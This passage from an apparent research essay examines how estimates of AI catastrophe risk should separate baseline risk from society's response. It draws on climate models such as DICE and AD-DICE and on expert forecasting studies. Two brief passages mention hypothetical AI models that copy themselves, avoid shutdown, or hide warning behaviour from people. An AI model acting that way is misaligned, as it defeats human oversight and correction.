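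The historical record is a fair objection, since Pielke and colleagues themselves describe the increases after 2000 as a reversal of the trend of previous decades, and a few unusual years are weak evidence about a whole century. A frozen baseline can still be useful, even though nobody expects technology to stay frozen, because it shows how much of the projected reduction in emissions depends on expected progress. In a news release from UCAR, the consortium that runs Wigley's research centre, Green says that this approach puts the full challenge "into clear view".

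An AI baseline can hide progress in the same way. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if safety methods never improve on today's, 30% if companies keep improving them at the current rate, and 10% if governments also respond. An expert who treats the current rate of improvement as business as usual will report 30% and 10%. Those figures show only half of the 40-point reduction needed to reach 10%. If the companies' progress stalls and the government response still removes two thirds of the risk, the remaining risk is about 17%, not 10%. A survey could also ask for the risk if safety methods never improve.

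Climate researchers could find the progress built into the scenarios because emissions can be broken down into measurable factors. Anyone with the scenario data can hold two of the four factors constant and repeat the calculation, or compare the assumed trends with several years of observations. An expert who gives a single probability for AI catastrophe usually hasn't published any separate factors that a reader could hold constant.

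### Separating adaptation from damage

The most direct precedent for avoiding double counting comes from DICE, William Nordhaus's economic model of climate change. It estimates the share of world output that will be lost to warming. People can reduce that loss by adapting, for instance by building dykes or changing crops, and DICE's damage estimates assume that they adapt in the best possible way. A modeller who wants to study adaptation can't simply subtract its benefits from those estimates, because the estimates already include them.

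de Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, solved this by working backwards to the damage without adaptation. They split DICE's net damage, *D*, into two parts:

*D* = *RD* + *PC*

*RD* is the *residual damage* that remains after people adapt, and *PC* is the *protection cost*, or what they spend on adapting. Residual damage depends on the *gross damage*, *GD*, which is what warming would cost if nobody adapted, and on the fraction of it that adaptation prevents, *P*:

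*RD* = *GD*(1 − *P*)

Protection costs rise ever more steeply as *P* increases, because people use the cheapest measures first. As a share of output, the cost is 0.115 × *P*^3.6. For each level of warming, the best *P* minimizes the sum of residual damage and protection cost.

The two parts are not visible in DICE, so de Bruin and colleagues needed outside evidence to separate them. They used published studies to limit how much damage adaptation could prevent and how much it could cost when carbon dioxide doubles. Within those limits, they chose the values that best reproduced DICE's original damages. For 2.3°C of warming, their published equations give these results:

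| Quantity | Share of output |
|---|---|
| Gross damage, with no adaptation | 1.86% |
| Residual damage, after adaptation prevents 30% | 1.30% |
| Protection cost | 0.16% |
| Net damage (residual damage plus protection cost) | 1.46% |

A modeller who mistook the 1.46% for gross damage and applied the same adaptation again would get about 1.2%, roughly a fifth too low. AD-DICE avoids this by starting from 1.86%. With adaptation at its best level, it closely reproduces DICE's results. These include the results for a world that makes no effort to cut emissions, which de Bruin and colleagues had not used to set the model's values. Over the whole period, that level of adaptation prevents a third of gross damage on average.

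The same method would work for an AI model that has to start from a published all-things-considered estimate. The modeller would choose values for *a*, *b* and *q* that reproduce the estimate before changing the response probability, *q*. Working in this order avoids applying the discount to the wrong figure. For example, an expert's estimate of 18% could come from the running example's values of 30%, 10% and 60%. If a new policy raised *q* to 80%, the model would give 14%.

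De Bruin and colleagues also found that leaving adaptation implicit did not distort DICE's advice on cutting emissions, as long as people adapt in the best way. An implicit response therefore causes problems only when someone tries to add or remove it.

The method's weak point is that different splits can fit the same total. De Bruin and colleagues tried a second formula for protection costs, and it reproduced DICE about as well as the first. Under both formulas, preventing 30% of gross damage costs about 0.15% of output, but preventing 43% costs 0.55% under the first and 0.82% under the second. The 18% could likewise come from a 24% risk without a response, a 12% risk with one and a 50% probability of a response. Raising that probability, *q*, to 80% then gives 14.4%, almost the same as before, but the risk without any response would be 24% instead of 30%.

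Climate economists had studies of sea walls and crops to narrow their choice of assumptions about how society would respond. There is little comparable evidence about how much an AI law or treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

DICE's builders also stated that they had assumed the best possible response, which may be too generous. *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009) notes several reasons why people may not adapt in the best way, and uses AD-DICE to estimate what such failures would cost. An AI expert's all-things-considered estimate normally allows for a late, weak or badly designed response as well as a good one. A modeller who borrowed DICE's assumption would therefore credit society with a better response than the expert did, and would overestimate the risk without a response when working back to it from the expert's estimate.

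## When the response depends on the danger or on the forecast

In the running example, the response has a 60% chance of coming however dangerous AI turns out to be. Real governments are more likely to act when a danger looks serious, and they may also act because someone has published an alarming forecast. Either link makes it harder to say what "the risk if no response comes" means.

### Two meanings of "no response"

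Suppose AI could turn out to be hard or easy to control, and the two are equally likely. In the hard world, the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a response and 30% with one. In the easy world, it is 4% without and 2% with. Because people notice danger, the response has an 80% chance of coming in the hard world and only a 20% chance in the easy one. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 500 are then hard and 500 are easy:

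| Kind of future | Number | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, response comes | 400 | 120 |
| Hard, no response | 100 | 50 |
| Easy, response comes | 100 | 2 |
| Easy, no response | 400 | 16 |

Catastrophe occurs in 122 of the 500 futures with a response (24.4%) and in 66 of the 500 without one (13.2%). The risk is nearly twice as high with a response, even though the response lowers it in both worlds, because most futures with a response are hard ones. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home, even though hospitals save lives.

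Those two figures are *conditional* risks, which describe the futures where the response happens to come and those where it doesn't. They are not the risks we would face if something unconnected with the danger decided whether the response came. The risk would then be the average of 30% and 2% if someone imposed the response in every future, and the average of 50% and 4% if someone withheld it in every future.

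| | With the response | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Risk if the response is imposed or withheld | 16% | 27% |

A government deciding whether to act needs the second row, where acting lowers the risk by 11 percentage points. An official who saw only the first row would conclude that acting raises it by 11 points. The two rows are identical in the running example because the response there is equally likely at every level of danger.

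A response can also look more effective than it is. Some dangers are worse precisely because they prevent a response, such as a catastrophe that arrives too fast for anyone to react. If the response had a 20% chance of happening in the hard world and an 80% chance in the easy one, the conditional risks would be 7.6% with it and 40.8% without. The response would seem to remove 81% of the risk, but imposing it would remove only 41%.

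### Which figures to convert

The formula *u* = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb* is exact for conditional risks. In the original example, the response occurs in half of all futures, so *u* is the average of 13.2% and 24.4%, or 18.8%. Putting the imposed and withheld figures into the same formula gives the average of 27% and 16%, or 21.5%, which is 2.7 percentage points too high.

The formula goes wrong because the response is more likely in the world where it helps more. It would remove 20 points of risk in the hard world and 2 in the easy one, an average of 11, so the formula takes a 50% chance of it to lower the risk by 5.5 points. But its chance is 80% in the hard world, which lowers the risk there by 16 points, and 20% in the easy world, which lowers it by 0.4. The average reduction is 8.2 points, which brings the risk from 27% down to 18.8%. The 2.7 points that the formula leaves out are a covariance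 like the one that can arise across experts, but within a single person's beliefs.

Each set of figures therefore leads to a different error. Conditional risks give the right *u*, but a business-as-usual estimate of 13.2% would imply a response discount of minus 42%. The withheld figure of 27% is a sensible business-as-usual estimate, but the usual formula for the discount gives 20% instead of the correct 30%. An analyst who starts from a published 18.8% and reverses a 20% discount will put the business-as-usual risk at 23.6% instead of 27%.

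The remedy is to apply the formula within each world and then average the results. This requires the expert's probability of the response if AI proves hard to control, and if it proves easy. A survey could also avoid the conversion by asking directly for *u*, the risk if the response were imposed, and the risk if it were withheld.

A respondent asked for the risk "if no response comes" might reason that governments would do nothing only if AI never looked dangerous, and so give a low figure. The wording "Suppose governments cannot act, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI" rules out that inference.

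### Experts' forecasts for particular laws

Experts do seem to make such inferences. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the adversarial collaboration in which the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people on each side read, debated and made forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute identified how well society will respond to dangerous AI as one of the four main disagreements between the groups. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, because of coordinated decisions, cost or something else. The median in the concerned group was 4%.

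The concerned group started at 25%. Six of its members lowered their estimates during the project and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and wrote, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". That person had apparently started with something close to a business-as-usual estimate, though the question didn't ask for one. If the 21% left regulation out entirely, accounting for it reduced the estimate by about 14% in relative terms.

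Participants also estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and what the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if each one happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the risk if the event didn't happen. For example, if someone puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of the event at 35%, and the risk after the event at 28%, the risk without it works out to 15.7%. Four of the events were responses to AI, and the table shows the concerned group's medians for them.

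| Response by 2030 | Chance it comes | Risk if it comes | Risk if it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months in AI capabilities research | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 0.41 |
| At least five of 12 US policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 0.65 |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 0.77 |
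| US rule requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 1.00 |

These are conditional risks, so they can't simply be used as values of *q*, *b* and *a*. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that participants could have considered only an event's effect or also what it would reveal about the world, and they believe most considered both. Their example is a US law that reduces risk, but whose passage signals that AI has become alarming enough for Congress to act. A forecaster could be more worried after such a law passed without thinking it did any harm.

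The ratio of 1.00 for mandatory testing could therefore mean that the concerned group thought tests would achieve nothing, or that their benefit would roughly cancel the bad news. The 0.41 for a pause may overstate how much a pause would help, because countries that can agree on one probably cooperate well in other ways too. For the 12 policies, the good effects clearly outweighed any bad news. In a version that required only four of the policies to pass, everyone in the concerned group would have become less worried if that had happened.

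The calculated column can be wrong if an expert considered only the law's effect when answering. In the two-world example, an expert with an overall estimate of 18.8% who answers "24.4% if the response comes" gets a calculated 13.2% for no response, which is the correct conditional risk. An expert with identical beliefs who considers only the law's effect answers 16% and gets a calculated 21.6%, which is neither the conditional risk nor the 27% risk if the response were withheld.

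The medians in each row can also come from different people, and participants spent about an hour on the 12 policies but only about ten minutes on each of the other responses. People also may not be good at predicting how a response will affect their own views. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their estimates very little, but in those same two months, a few of them changed their estimates substantially because policymakers had started paying attention.

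### Warning events

A disaster caused by AI would be evidence of danger and a reason to act. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about *escalating warning shots*, meaning two AI-caused disasters by 2030. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second would have to be ten times as large and happen within three years of the first.

The concerned group's starting estimate was 25%. Its median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the one-hour version. With more thought, the median participant treated the same event as lowering the risk instead of raising it, perhaps because people had time to consider how the world would react. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median represents very few participants. The sceptics' estimate rose with more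 thought, from 0.32% to 1.3%, and both figures were above their starting estimate of 0.1%.

In the two-world example, two experts who agree about politics and about how well the response would work can still disagree about whether a disaster would make humanity safer, because they may disagree about how much it raises the chance of the hard world. Suppose a disaster makes the response certain. Beforehand, the hard world had a 50% chance and the overall risk was 18.8%. If the disaster raises that chance to 55%, the risk falls to 17.4%, because the guaranteed response reduces the risk by more than the higher chance of the hard world increases it. If the disaster raises the chance to 80%, the risk climbs to 24.4%. At 60%, the two effects cancel and the risk stays at 18.8%.

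Participants split in the same way over a test result. They considered whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Five concerned participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points, while two would have lowered theirs, one of them from 60% to 3%. That person thought a model that openly displayed such abilities would probably be safe. Another participant expected the finding to make an adequate policy response more likely but also to mean that dangerous AI was closer, and said, "I don't know how it all washes out".

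*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern for a milder kind of warning. The researchers interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change their estimates of AI-caused extinction. One was *administrative disempowerment*, which could mean that by 2030 AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

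Will Aldred, commenting on the summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, noted that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after such an event as without one. Their confidence surprised Aldred, since a warning could also spur politicians and the public to act. The most dangerous systems might also be good at avoiding behaviour that would warn people, so the absence of a warning would not be very reassuring.

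Only four to six experts answered each question of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues scaled their answers to the whole group's average extinction estimate of 17%, so the figures don't represent any one person's beliefs. The nature of the event may also matter. Frozen bank accounts might not frighten governments as much as mass deaths would, and a country that had already handed such powers to AI might struggle to take them back. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume every warning raises *q* by the same amount.

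Superforecasters in the same project rated another question the most informative of those compared. It was about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectually. Specifying the response as well as the disaster removes much of the ambiguity, because forecasters no longer have to guess whether the deaths would lead to effective action.

### Forecasts that change the response

A forecast can also affect the response directly. Suppose an institute pools experts' estimates and publishes a single forecast, *f*, and governments react so that the response probability is twice the forecast, or *q* = 2*f*. With the running example's 30% risk without a response and 10% with one, the risk after publication is

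*u* = 0.30 − 0.20 × 2*f* = 0.30 − 0.4*f*

If the institute publishes 30%, the response has a 60% chance and the risk drops to 18%. If it corrects its forecast to 18%, governments relax, the response probability falls to 36%, and the risk rises to 22.8%. Both forecasts were wrong because the institute published them. A forecast *f* remains correct after publication only if *f* = 0.30 − 0.4*f*, which gives *f* = 0.30/1.4, or 21.4%. At that level the response has a 42.9% chance, and the risk matches the forecast at 21.4%.

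Here the institute would reach 21.4% by trial and error, since each error is 40% as large as the one before. Trial and error doesn't always work, though. If the risk were 90% without a response and 10% with one, the self-consistent forecast would be 34.6%. But an institute that began by forecasting 10% would find that the risk had risen to 74%. Publishing that figure would make a response certain and bring the risk back to 10%, so the institute could keep switching between the two forecasts forever.

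*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* presents such cases as a paradox in which there may be no accurate forecast. A reader replied that some forecast must stay accurate after it is published, as long as the risk changes smoothly with the forecast. On a graph of the resulting risk against the forecast, an unbroken curve has to cross the line where the two are equal. The same holds for many forecasts published together.

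The guarantee fails if the response has a sharp trigger. Suppose governments act if the forecast is 20% or higher and otherwise do nothing. Any forecast of at least 20% then leads to a risk of 10%, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 30%, so every forecast is wrong. Uncertainty about the trigger can make a correct forecast possible again. If the forecaster thinks the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 15% and 25%, a forecast of 20% has a 50% chance of setting off the response, and the risk is 20%, which matches the forecast.

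Alarm could also make people give up. If governments responded only to forecasts *below* 20%, because higher ones convinced them that acting was hopeless, then forecasts of 10% and 30% would both be self-consistent. The institute couldn't choose between them on accuracy alone, and its choice would determine the risk the world faced.

Pooling makes the loop harder to handle. Governments see only the average, not the individual answers, so each expert would have to guess the published average before estimating *q*. If everyone expects an average of 30%, and therefore a 60% chance of a response, they will all answer 18%. The published average will then be 18%, and a response will be less likely than they assumed.

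Most forecasts have far less influence than this. If raising a forecast by ten points made the response only one point more likely, the risk would fall by 0.2 points, which is much smaller than the other uncertainties. The loop matters mainly for prominent forecasts that reach governments shortly before a decision.

### Why a business-as-usual estimate escapes the loop

A business-as-usual estimate doesn't have to account for its own effect. In the first example, publishing "30% if governments do nothing" may make action more likely, but it doesn't change what would happen without action, so the estimate can still be true if the warning succeeds. Such estimates also ease a dilemma that *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* attributes to climate scientists, who worry that forecasts which allow for society's response will reduce the fear that drives that response.

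The risk if the response were withheld stays the same when a forecast changes the chance of a response, but the risk among futures without a response can change. In the two-world example, suppose an alarming report raises the chance of a response in the hard world from 80% to 95%. Futures without a response are then even more likely to be easy ones, so the risk among them falls from 13.2% to 6.7%. The risk if the response were withheld is still 27%.

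If people act, nobody can score that 27%, as with the Y2K bug. Scoring it on smaller AI hazards that society ignored would be unfair if the two-world figures applied to them. Most of the ignored hazards would be mild, so only 13.2% would cause disasters, and a correct forecast of 27% would look about twice as high as it should be.

A fairer test would need cases where who received the response depended on something other than the danger. For example, a safety rule might apply only to companies above a certain size, and researchers could compare accident rates just above and just below the cutoff. This could test forecasts about ordinary accidents, provided companies didn't change size to avoid the rule. A global catastrophe would affect companies on both sides of the cutoff, so the comparison couldn't test a forecast of one.
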